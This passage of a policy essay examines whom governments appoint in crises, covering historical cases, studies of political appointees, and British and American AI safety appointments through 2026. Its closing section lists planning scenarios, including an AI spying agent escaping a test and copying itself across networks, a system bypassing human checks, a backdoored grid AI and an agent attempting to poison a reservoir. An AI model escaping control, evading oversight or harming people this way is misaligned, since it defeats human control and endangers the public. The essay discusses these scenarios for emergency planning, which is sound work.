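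| Jay Hallen, 24, in charge of reopening Baghdad's stock exchange | None | None | None | None | None known | Exchange opened months late, according to its Iraqi chairman |
| Nate Cavanaugh, 28, DOGE employee | None evident | None known | DOGE's leaders | None | None known | Judge ruled his grant cuts unlawful |

Age does not separate the successes from the failures, since Ramsey was younger than Cavanaugh. But all five successful people under 40 had worked for or studied under an influential person who could vouch for them. Slaoui had no obvious patron, but he had run a large vaccine business. A patron probably matters most to people too young to have a public reputation.

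### Five possible advantages

Expertise clearly helps people do a crisis job well. Bingham could tell which vaccine companies were answering her honestly, whereas Hallen had to learn what a stock exchange did while setting one up. But expertise is a less reliable way to get the job. Frederick Burkle had worked in three war zones yet lost the Iraqi health post to someone the White House considered loyal, while Roy Johnson took charge of ARPA with no technical training.

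An expert on the subject in the headlines may not be an expert on the task the government needs done. Steven Rattner knew finance rather than cars, and the car companies' urgent problem was debt.

Kashkari got his post within three days of the rescue law because someone in power trusted him. Such trust isn't essential, since Harry Wilson joined Rattner's team after sending an unsolicited résumé. It also doesn't guarantee good work. Michael Brown joined FEMA through a friend and resigned after Hurricane Katrina. A patron's trust is probably a better guide when the patron has seen the person do similar work, as Rabi had when he supervised Ramsey's physics and Hitch had as Enthoven's boss at RAND.

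Bush's proposal, written before the crisis, got him both the agency he wanted and its chairmanship. More often, someone other than the proposer got the job. Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency, and Tom Ridge ran the department that followed. Peter Marks helped design Operation Warp Speed and then went back to regulating vaccines. Bush's plan may have helped him more because it called for a small committee of scientists, and he had already discussed the problem with its future members, while a huge new department was always likely to go to a politician.

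Practical knowledge of government helped Deese, whose colleagues relied on him to explain how the White House made decisions. Bingham had very little, but Nick Elliott and his officials knew how to get a contract approved. An outsider can apparently manage without this knowledge if someone on the team has it and the outsider listens to them. An experienced official could have told Cavanaugh that he had no legal authority to cancel humanities grants.

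Being available at short notice helped some outsiders get appointed. York gave it as one of three reasons for his appointment to ARPA, and the Treasury chose its first TARP managers partly because they could start at once. It therefore helps to work for a university that grants leave or a firm that can spare a partner for six months. But the young volunteers who looked for masks in 2020 could also start immediately, so availability probably matters only in choosing between people who are already plausible candidates.

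### People whom nobody called

Histories of these crises are mostly about people who were recruited. This creates survivorship bias, the error of judging what leads to success from the successes alone. Wilson's résumé worked, for example, but there is almost no record of the hundreds that followed it, so his story does not show that sending one is likely to work. The odds of being recruited also vary enormously between crises. OSRD had involved most of the country's leading physicists before the United States entered the war, so a well-known physicist needed little luck. No later crisis recruited from one profession to the same extent.

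In 2020, an informal group of doctors and security experts exchanged emails about the pandemic under the name "Red Dawn", after the film. They are the best-documented example of people who prepared for a crisis and then watched others manage it. Several had worked on the national pandemic plan of the mid-2000s. The New Republic traces that work to 2005, when President Bush read a history of the 1918 influenza and realised that the country had no effective plan.

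Carter Mecher, who helped write the plan, was a senior medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs. On 28 January 2020 he warned that international and American health agencies were "behind the curve", according to *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (2020). In February another member, James Lawler, told hospital executives to expect 96 million infections and as many as 480,000 deaths unless the country responded aggressively. American deaths passed 480,000 about a year later.

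The emailed warnings went to 25 federal officials at various times, including senior medical advisers in four departments, according to ABC News' *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team*. Jerome Adams, the surgeon general, received several of the messages, according to the watchdog group American Oversight. When one member described a woman with no symptoms who had infected five relatives, the health department's Robert Kadlec replied, "Eva is this true?!" He saw at once that such spread would leave a large gap in the government's screening of travellers.

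Yet the planners had access but no authority. Dan Hanfling, one of the group, told ABC News that it was hard to say how much reached the top. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, said he had not paid much attention to the emails. Another member, Tom Bossert, might have been a patron, but he had left his post as President Trump's homeland security adviser in 2018.

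Officials also had evidence that seemed to show the virus did not spread easily. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) traced some 850 contacts of 12 early patients and found only two infections, both in spouses. The planners gave more weight to the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship on which 691 people caught the virus in just over two weeks. They were right, but a ship is unusually crowded, and a cautious official might have wanted more evidence before closing schools. Faulty CDC tests then delayed that evidence.

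The writer Michael Lewis also blamed the administration, saying in CBS News' *Doctors, scientists who warned officials about oncoming pandemic* that it had "abdicated responsibility" and left the planners to fill the gap. His book about them, *The Premonition*, made several of them famous. One of its three main characters, Mecher, already worked for the government and was writing to its officials almost daily, but nobody put him in charge. Time wrote that the American government never approached any of the three, which doesn't fit Mecher's case.

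The Tyee's *Hot Pandemic Book Poses Danger* (2021) called the book "very one-sided". Stories of ignored experts also have a selection problem, because writers look for people who turned out to be right. Few books are written about experts who urged drastic action against an outbreak that then faded, but an official reading emails from both kinds of expert in January could not have known which would be right.

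At least one planner got an important role in the response. Matthew Hepburn, an Army infectious disease doctor, had advised the group to treat the outbreak as the next pandemic and scale back later if it proved mild. By December 2020 he was leading vaccine development at Operation Warp Speed, according to the Military Health System's *Hepburn DOD role in Operation Warp Speed was transformative* (2020). He had also done vaccine research and invested in new vaccine technology for the Pentagon's research agency, according to Georgetown University's *Dr. Matthew Hepburn*. His experience suited the job, and he already worked for the government.

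### A reserve without money

The State Department's Civilian Response Corps was meant to have experts ready before the next conflict like Iraq. In 2004, the Bush administration set up an office to coordinate such work, and Congress wrote the office and the corps into law in October 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping and Stabilization Missions Abroad*.

The plan called for 250 full-time federal employees who could reach a crisis within two to five days, and 2,000 other federal employees who could follow within 30 to 45 days. A reserve of 2,000 more people would sign up for four years, train for two weeks a year and go overseas if called.

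The reserve was the part of the corps meant for people outside the federal government. Tufts Journal (2009) reported in April that Congress had provided $140 million for the corps in two bills, but that the reserve still had no funding. The State Department later folded the coordinating office into a new bureau.

The reserve was probably the easiest part to postpone. Full-time staff have work to do between emergencies and a department that wants to keep them, while a reservist costs money to train and may never be deployed. By 2009 the United States was trying to leave Iraq rather than prepare for another occupation, so few people felt an urgent need for the reserve when it would have required funding.

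### Do outsiders run programmes worse?

Statistics can reduce the bias of relying on famous cases because they include little-known managers. David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) compared the political appointees and career officials who ran federal bureaus under George W. Bush. It used a rating system that scored each programme from 0 to 100, based on 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions answered by the White House budget office and the agencies. Results counted for half the score, and purpose, planning and management made up the rest.

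Lewis matched 614 programmes to the people in charge of them. Programmes under career managers averaged about 70 points, against 64 for Senate-confirmed appointees and 59 for appointees in the Senior Executive Service. Because some programmes are harder to run than others, he adjusted for their type, size and political origins, and appointees' programmes still scored 5 to 6 points lower. This real but modest difference is enough to move a programme from the 90th percentile to the 95th.

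He then looked for the reason and found that managers who had previously worked in the bureau they led scored 4 to 5 points higher. Each additional ten months in the job added 2 to 2.5 points, though the benefit eventually levelled off. About 71% of career managers had worked in their bureau before, compared with 25% of Senate-confirmed appointees, and career managers had held their posts for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for the appointees. Multiplying these differences by the estimated effects gives about 2 points for bureau experience and perhaps 3 or 4 for time in the job, which would explain most of the gap.

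Appointees' usual strengths did not make up for this. Neither experience of managing a business nor a higher degree had a measurable effect on the total score. Experience in Congress or the White House helped managers give a programme a clear purpose but did not improve the results.

The study has several weaknesses. The budget office also gave each programme an overall verdict, from "ineffective" to "effective", and Lewis found no reliable gap in these verdicts after his adjustments. The effects of experience and time in the job became smaller and less certain when he compared managers within the same department. Appointees may have run programmes that were harder in ways he could not measure. But the White House had more reason to flatter its own appointees than to flatter career officials, so any bias in the scores may have hidden part of the gap.

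His findings apply only partly to a crisis. The NDRC and the Vaccine Taskforce were new, so a career official would not have had the advantage of knowing the organisation. Experience in other federal departments made no clear difference to the scores. An outsider may therefore be at much less of a disadvantage in a new body than in an old one. But short stays are still a problem when the work lasts longer than the emergency.

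In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (2012), Gallo and Lewis extended the work to 1,016 programmes and looked separately at managers who had come from the president's campaign or party. These managers' programmes scored 9 to 13 points below those of other appointees. That gap is much larger than the one between appointees in general and career officials, which suggests that why an outsider was chosen matters more than whether the manager was an outsider.

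That result rests on only 16 people, who ran 84 programmes. The gap also shrank to between 4 and 6 points, and became statistically doubtful, in comparisons of programmes within the same department. The scores were controversial. Only 44% of career executives involved in the ratings thought they reflected real differences between programmes even some of the time. Gallo and Lewis therefore repeated the analysis using only agencies where most executives had some confidence in the scores, and the gap remained.

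Later research mostly agrees. In a review of the evidence, Lewis (2024) reported that agencies with more political appointees answer requests for information more slowly and sign more expensive contracts. But he also described a study of 15 years of state budget forecasts, in which the most accurate forecasts came from offices that combined career and political staff. Offices with only career staff were too cautious, and those with only political staff were too optimistic. Bingham's industry experts and Elliott's officials were a similar combination, as were Slaoui and General Perna.

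Leaving posts empty also does harm. Mark Richardson, Christopher Piper and Lewis found in 2025 that vacancies in Senate-confirmed posts affect how well agencies perform important tasks, according to a summary by PoliSciData. In an emergency, the alternative to an inexperienced outsider is often nobody, as it was in much of the occupation of Iraq. Appointing the outsider may then be better than leaving the post empty, even if a seasoned manager would do the job better.

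The international evidence is broader but harder to interpret. *What does the evidence tell us about merit principles and government performance?* (Oliveira, Abner and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 96 studies and found that merit hiring generally went with better government performance and less corruption. The results for politicisation were more varied. Nearly half of the studies compared governments or employees at a single point in time, so they cannot easily show whether merit hiring improves a government or whether better governments hire on merit.

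### Does a crisis favour expertise or loyalty?

Neither the two studies of programme ratings nor Lewis's review separates emergency appointments from ordinary ones, so they cannot show directly whether presidents choose differently under pressure.

Lewis describes two presidential habits that would conflict in a crisis. Presidents want people they trust in charge of their main priorities, and a serious crisis quickly becomes one. But they are more careful about appointments to technical agencies and to agencies where a failure would be damaging and easy to see. They tend to put political supporters where it is hard to connect an agency's work with its results.

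If this holds in emergencies, expertise should count for more when everyone will soon know whether the job has been done. Several of the cases fit. Trials would show whether a vaccine worked, and the public could see whether HealthCare.gov let them buy insurance. It took much longer to judge whether someone was reforming an Iraqi ministry well, and loyalty counted for more there. Britain's Test and Trace fits less well. Its failures were easy to see, yet Boris Johnson chose Dido Harding, a fellow Conservative who was new to the work.

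## Whom have governments turned to as alarm about AI has grown?

Since 2023 Britain and the United States have repeatedly created posts and task forces because of fears about AI. AI has not yet caused an emergency on the scale of the 2008 crash or COVID-19, so these appointments are the closest there is to direct evidence of whom the two governments would choose in a worse crisis. In 2023 and 2024 both gave AI safety specialists some authority. In 2026, when the alarm was much greater, they relied mostly on people who worked in government or had done so before.

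### An investor's warning in Britain

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times urging governments to slow down "the race to God-like AI". Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-founded the concert website Songkick and helped write a well-known annual survey of AI research. He suggested confining work on the most advanced systems to a highly secure facility under government supervision.

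Nine weeks later Rishi Sunak's government made Hogarth chair of a new taskforce on advanced AI, soon called the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. He reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government said it had modelled the organisation on the Vaccine Taskforce, and Hogarth had some of the same strengths as Kate Bingham. He had spent years assessing AI startups and knew many of the people who ran them. The essay must have drawn attention to him, but someone outside the industry could hardly have gotten the job by writing it.

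Hogarth got the job, but the government did not adopt his plan, the opposite of what happened to Gary Hart and Warren Rudman with their homeland security agency. His taskforce tested AI models with their developers' consent and had no power to slow anyone down.

Hogarth had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, one of the leading developers. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built the most advanced models. Three years later, an American appointee lost his post over a past connection with Anthropic.

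When Hogarth arrived, the government employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. He recruited academics such as Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge, and then people from AI companies. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of advanced AI. Her Oxford doctorate was on who would govern the technology. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, followed in early 2024. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025.

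Leung became the institute's chief technology officer, and Irving ran much of its research. These were senior roles because they controlled technical programmes, and Leung and Irving reached them without rising through the civil service grades. Like the young physicists of 1940, they joined an organisation with nobody already in post, and someone who understood their field hired them.

Ollie Ilott, the official who ran the taskforce under Hogarth, had a very different career. He had led the domestic side of the prime minister's private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office team on COVID-19 strategy in the early months of the pandemic. His experience of getting decisions from Downing Street complemented his new colleagues' expertise in testing AI models. He became the institute's first director.

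### From the institute to Downing Street

In 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. She is the clearest example of an AI safety specialist in a senior role, since she advised a head of government directly. But by then she had worked in government for about two years. The alarm of 2023 led to her post in a new organisation, and she presumably became adviser because of her work there.

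The adviser's job covered much more than safety. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Leung with securing an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine and establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country, as well as building the institute. A specialist who could talk only about catastrophic risks would probably have been much less useful to a prime minister.

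In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set up an AI Taskforce in a new central office that combined Downing Street with core parts of the Cabinet Office. He also moved responsibility for UK AISI into that office. Narayan was to lead the taskforce and attend cabinet. Patrick Vallance, by then Lord Vallance, became the taskforce's chair and reported directly to Burnham.

According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce would learn from the Vaccine Taskforce, and Vallance was best known for leading it. But Bingham had chaired the Vaccine Taskforce while it chose and bought the vaccines. Burnham therefore copied the model but gave the chair to Vallance, an experienced insider who had spent five years as chief scientific adviser and had since been science minister.

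Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott got the top official's job in August. A director general is one rank below a permanent secretary. After three years working alongside AI researchers, Ilott had both knowledge of the subject and a long record in Whitehall, a combination few outsiders could match.

Leung gave up both her full-time posts at the end of September, for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

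These choices are imperfect evidence of whom a government would turn to in a crisis. The taskforce's main purpose was to use AI to improve public services and increase economic growth, and Vallance and Ilott suited that purpose well. Burnham might have looked for different people for a body meant to deal with a dangerous model.

### The first American institute

President Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a lawyer already working on economic policy at the White House, where she had helped with Biden's executive order on AI. She had the trust of her colleagues, and her expertise was in policy rather than AI research.

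The technical expert was Paul Christiano, whom the Commerce Department made head of AI safety in April 2024. At OpenAI he had helped develop the method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, which most chatbots now depend on. He then founded a non-profit research centre on AI safety and sat on the advisory board of Hogarth's taskforce. Before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to him because they feared his links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned about AI catastrophes, would compromise the agency's objectivity.

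Kelly reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal. She left in February 2025, a year after her appointment and about two weeks after President Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. Goldman (2026) suggested in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials may have worsened its relations with the new administration.

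In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the center continued to test advanced models.

### Collin Burns's few days

In April 2026 Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company allowed only about 40 organisations to use it. The administration had opposed most oversight of AI, but Goldman found that concern about Mythos was a main reason it began to consider testing models before release. Kevin Hassett, who ran the National Economic Council, said in May that developers should release future models only after the models were "proven safe", like a new drug.

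That gave CAISI a much more important job, and the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to lead it. In his best-known research, he studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He would have been the first AI safety specialist to run the American testing body, but he lost the post almost at once.

The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* says the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he was asked to resign as director after the White House realised where he had worked. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment.

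In the other account, Burns never fully took up the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cited people familiar with the matter who said he was still completing the entry process when the Commerce Department chose someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's article, in the conservative Daily Signal, at first said Burns would leave CAISI, but the outlet later corrected this.

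The two accounts differ mainly on whether Burns was ever really the director. Both could be nearly true, since a new federal employee may have a title and an office before the paperwork is finished. They differ less on the reason, which the Commerce Department did not give. The explanation involving Anthropic fits the circumstances well, because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions and the defence secretary had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

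Burns evidently had a patron in the Commerce Department but, unlike Herbert York and Brian Deese, had no supporters close to the president. His supporters seem not to have told the White House about him. As with Frederick Burkle, the physician who lost the Iraqi health post in 2003, the objection to Burns had nothing to do with competence.

The administration's quarrel was with Anthropic, not with AI companies in general, and a researcher from Google or xAI might have kept the job. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and many of the people who understand those models best have worked for at least one of those companies. A candidate's former employer can therefore suddenly become a political problem.

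### Chris Fall and an acting director

Chris Fall, who got the post instead, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He then spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the government. He had long experience of managing research, but AI safety was not his speciality. In early May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

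Fall resigned after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue who had been director of NIST only since 30 June, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. A Commerce official said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department had not described the job as temporary when it announced Fall in April, so this explanation may be partly an attempt to make his departure look planned.

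The department promised a new director within weeks. By early November it still had not named one, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

The vacancy probably mattered less to the administration because CAISI was not in charge of AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described who had influence in June, when the administration was imposing export controls on Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter to the company and discussed access to advanced models with foreign governments, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had no direct responsibility for testing AI, but Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to him. He also persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to take seriously what Mythos might do to banks.

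Two investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had shaped much of the administration's AI policy, but Sacks had left his White House post in March and Krishnan was about to leave. Their influence passed to cabinet members and to Ryan Baasch, an aide at the National Economic Council who had worked with them. A senior adviser to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was also leaving, which further reduced the White House's technical expertise. The new alarm increased the influence of several people who were already powerful, but the White House brought in no one to replace the experts who left.

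### What the June order did for recruits

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. In it, he asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret networks, would decide which models were capable enough to qualify. The director had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, among others.

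*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days through the US Tech Force. OPM had started this programme in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies, mostly early-career people on two-year terms.

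The order therefore gave existing officials the power to decide which models were dangerous, and gave newcomers a quicker way into working-level jobs. A Tech Force engineer might do valuable work on a security flaw that Mythos had found, but would need several promotions to have a say in policy. The order also specified cybersecurity, which overlaps with AI safety but is a different profession, so someone who studies whether a model will deceive its developers would not necessarily qualify.

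New money did not always lead to outside appointments either. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, requested $5 million for an AI programme in the 2026 budget year and $138 million for the next. In September it chose Ronzelle Green as its chief AI officer, replacing a brigadier general. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reported that Green had led research at the agency that analyses satellite images, and had earlier managed information technology for another defence agency. Both men already held the required clearances, which an outsider might have waited months to get.

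### The task force of October

By September there were alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House on 29 September, and the companies signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. That day he also ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably as a result.

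On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Combs (2026), in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, noted that Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He had been a corporate lawyer before that and a federal prosecutor afterward, and he had been director of national intelligence for less than three months.

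ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed three other members of the AI task force. Andrew Ferguson, a lawyer, chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had been a senior executive at Uber. Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, had been a partner in a venture capital firm. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also listed the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks as members, and described Ferguson as joint leader with Clayton.

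The group reports to Trump and Wiles. It has 120 days to explain AI's risks and opportunities and to determine what the federal government should be responsible for, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

Several of the eight know the technology business well, but none is an AI safety specialist. Seven already held government posts, and Sacks had held one until that spring. The selection resembles that of Tom Ridge after September 11. A president who wants departments to cooperate will naturally pick people who can speak for them, and a researcher with no budget or staff would have had trouble directing the defence secretary. The task force may still employ specialists to write its report, as the 9/11 Commission employed investigators, and those specialists could then have considerable influence without holding senior posts.

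The White House meanwhile became more involved with CAISSI. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had confirmed the plan when Reuters published, but in November ABC News cited two former officials as saying that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

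Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, and the centre had already stopped publishing its research. Others thought that being closer to the president would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre had only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The move could be a promotion for the three officials. Nobody has published their names, so it is impossible to say whether they are AI safety specialists. If they are, this would be the best recent example of specialists moving from inside an agency toward the centre of American government.

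### Counting the appointments

The table covers 20 people to whom the two governments gave AI responsibilities between 2023 and October 2026, and groups them by their background at the time. Hogarth appears as an investor, and Sacks as a returning official because he had recently left the White House. Burns appears even though he may never have formally taken office.

| Background | Britain | United States | Total |
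|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting officials and ministers | Ilott, Narayan | Kelly, Raman, Green, Clayton, Ferguson and five other task force members | 12 |
| Returning officials | Vallance | Fall, Sacks | 3 |
| Investors | Hogarth | None | 1 |
| AI safety specialists | Leung, Irving | Christiano, Burns | 4 |

The totals somewhat exaggerate the officials' lead, because a task force seat adds little to a cabinet secretary's work. Counting only Clayton and Ferguson from the October group reduces sitting officials to seven of 14 people and leaves specialists at four. The list also omits the technical experts whom UK AISI and CAISI have hired at lower levels.

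Specialists did best while governments were mainly worried about what AI might do later. Leung, Irving and Christiano all entered government in 2023 or early 2024, when the two institutes were new and small. Once ministers and presidents saw AI as urgent for security and economic growth, they gave the leading posts to people they already knew. Burns was the only specialist from outside government among those chosen in 2026, and he held the post for a few days.

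This fits David Lewis's finding that presidents want people they trust in charge of their main priorities. It fits less well with his finding that they are more careful about technical agencies where failure would be obvious. If a testing agency missed a dangerous model, the failure would be very visible, yet CAISI has gone months without a permanent director. Perhaps the White House does not expect to be blamed, since the testing is voluntary and the companies have promised to police themselves.

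### How much is due to one administration?

Twelve of the 20 people got their AI responsibilities from Trump's second administration, and only one of them was a specialist. The other governments chose the remaining eight, three of whom were specialists. With such small numbers, one or two different decisions would change the comparison. Trump's quarrel with Anthropic was also unusual. Burns might well have been running CAISI at the end of the year if the president had been on good terms with the company.

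American and British governments of different parties, not just Trump's, have mostly wanted specialists to run the science and someone else to run the organisation. Under Biden, a White House aide ran the American institute, and Christiano worked below her. In Britain, an investor chaired the taskforce and a career official directed it, while Leung and Irving were in charge of technical work. The main exception is Leung's time in Downing Street, which came after a Conservative government hired her and a Labour one promoted her.

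Britain also moved toward insiders in 2026. It had no comparable dispute with a company, but its insiders had learned more about AI by then. In 2023 hardly any official understood advanced AI, so Hogarth had to find people who did. By 2026 Ilott had worked on it for three years, and the government could promote him without the risk of hiring an outsider. Much the same happened at the Pentagon after McNamara, once the armed services had their own analysts.

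Two pending appointments could still change this pattern. In September the British government said it would appoint a new AI adviser to the prime minister, and in early November CAISSI still had no permanent director.

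## Would an AI crisis open senior posts to AI safety specialists?

A serious AI crisis would probably bring many AI safety specialists into government for weeks or months, but few of them into senior roles. Officials would urgently need the specialists' knowledge, but could get most of it without giving them authority over policy or money. How many reached senior roles would depend a good deal on the kind of crisis and on who was in power.

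### Why specialists might rise

The best argument for specialists is that few officials can judge an advanced AI model. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, examines how the United States could staff its response to an AI emergency. It reports that CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff in 2025, while the leading AI companies employed hundreds of researchers on safety and security. It also cites current and former officials who said that people with real expertise in both AI and a second field, such as biology, were exceedingly rare. A president deciding whether to shut down a misbehaving system would want to know what it was doing, and might have nobody on staff who could explain it.

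People outside the AI safety field make the same complaint. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that a few informed analysts could have predicted AI's soaring demand for energy years ago, but the government had neither the staff nor the mandate to do it.

A crisis might also create a new organisation with posts to fill, as the fall of France did in 1940. The task force Trump announced in October 2026 must recommend what the federal government should be responsible for, so a plan for a new body could exist before the next emergency. But Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, found that crises tend to activate existing arrangements rather than create new ones. It wants governments to give their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and place some of their staff close to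 political leaders. That would mainly help specialists already working at an institute.

### Why officials would probably stay in charge

Agencies with legal powers and trained staff would lead the response to most security emergencies. In one scenario in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a foreign state has tampered with the AI system that protects the power grid. Government experts expected the task force to include the FBI, the Energy Department, the intelligence director's office and FEMA, as well as CAISI.

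Officials have already shown that they can take drastic action on AI without first appointing a specialist. In June 2026, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Ties to AI companies can also disqualify people, as happened to Collin Burns, who was removed from the top job at CAISI. This objection may not last. Within weeks, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the White House was realising it needed Anthropic, his former employer. But a specialist cannot know years in advance which company the government will favour when a crisis comes.

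Security clearances are a more predictable problem. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence takes at least six months and often over a year. The government's reported waits have since shortened, but a crisis could easily end before an ordinary applicant was cleared. Most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad, and those who have not become citizens cannot get a clearance. Still, agencies can let people start work before their clearance is complete, and a determined president can make agencies move faster.

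A leader's preference for people he already trusts is harder to get around. In mid-September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Trump as having "zero interest in hand-wringing about dystopian risks". Less than three weeks later, Trump announced his task force and put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Trump had apparently become more worried about AI, but he did not turn to the people who had long been concerned about it.

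Even specialists who get government jobs may not keep them. Most of the US AI Safety Institute's employees were still on probation in February 2025 because the institute was new. That exposed them to the administration's mass firings of probationary staff, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

The shortage of knowledge is a strong reason to consult specialists but a weaker reason to put them in charge. A cabinet secretary who does not understand a model can ask a specialist, but a specialist the president does not know cannot earn the president's trust as quickly.

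### How the kind of crisis matters

Specialists would have their best chance of getting senior posts after a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments but not so severe that they can no longer respond. Even then, their chances would depend heavily on what had gone wrong.

Suppose someone released a free model as good as Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting software flaws, and criminals used it against thousands of companies and hospitals. The National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency would take charge, because they already have the people and the authority. But one expert told O'Brien and colleagues that the cyber agencies had an acute shortage of staff who could manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity, so a specialist with experience of both might do well. Someone who studies whether models deceive their developers would have less to offer.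 Politicians might also treat the episode as a reason to restrict free models rather than to worry about AI escaping control.

A loss-of-control incident would suit safety specialists much better. In another scenario from the report, American intelligence agencies build an AI agent for spying, which breaks out of a test and copies itself across networks in several countries. Responders must recognise it when it imitates normal activity, cut off its computing power and money, and work out why it left the test. Few people outside the AI safety field have studied these problems.

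But the intelligence agencies would presumably want to keep the response secret, which would favour people with clearances. If a company's model escaped instead, the company's own engineers would know it best, and the government could get their help without hiring anyone. The reports of escaping AI systems in September 2026 did not get a safety specialist onto Trump's task force. A more damaging incident might, though if it unfolded fast enough there would be no time to appoint anyone.

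Mass job losses would probably do the least to open senior posts to safety specialists. If AI put millions of people out of work within a year or two, leaders would turn to economists and to officials from the Treasury and the Labor Department. The damage would appear gradually in employment statistics, leaving time for ordinary appointments. Safety specialists could help forecast which tasks AI would take over next, but their knowledge of how to contain a model would not prepare them well to redesign unemployment insurance.

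### The plan for a surge

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in 2025, is the most detailed plan for getting outside experts into government during an AI crisis. Surge capacity means arrangements made in advance for bringing in such experts quickly. The paper's six authors came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. They asked people working in AI security which emergencies were plausible within two to five years, and chose seven, none of them economic.

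| Scenario | What the outside experts would do |
|---|---|
| A company's model works out secret details of American spy satellites from public information | Find out what it revealed and whether other models could do the same |
| A military warning system raises false alarms and bypasses the required human checks | Discover why, and restore human control |
| A foreign state activates a hidden flaw in the AI that defends the power grid | Find the flaw and design a safe way to override the system |
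| An American AI spying agent escapes from a test and copies itself | Track down the copies and help others block them |
| Hackers steal and publish a model that is good at biological design | Judge the danger and protect other companies' models |
| An attacker tricks a model into helping to create and release a new pathogen | Trace which AI tools the attacker used and strengthen their safeguards |
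| A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to get it into a reservoir | Shut down the agent and check for similar ones |

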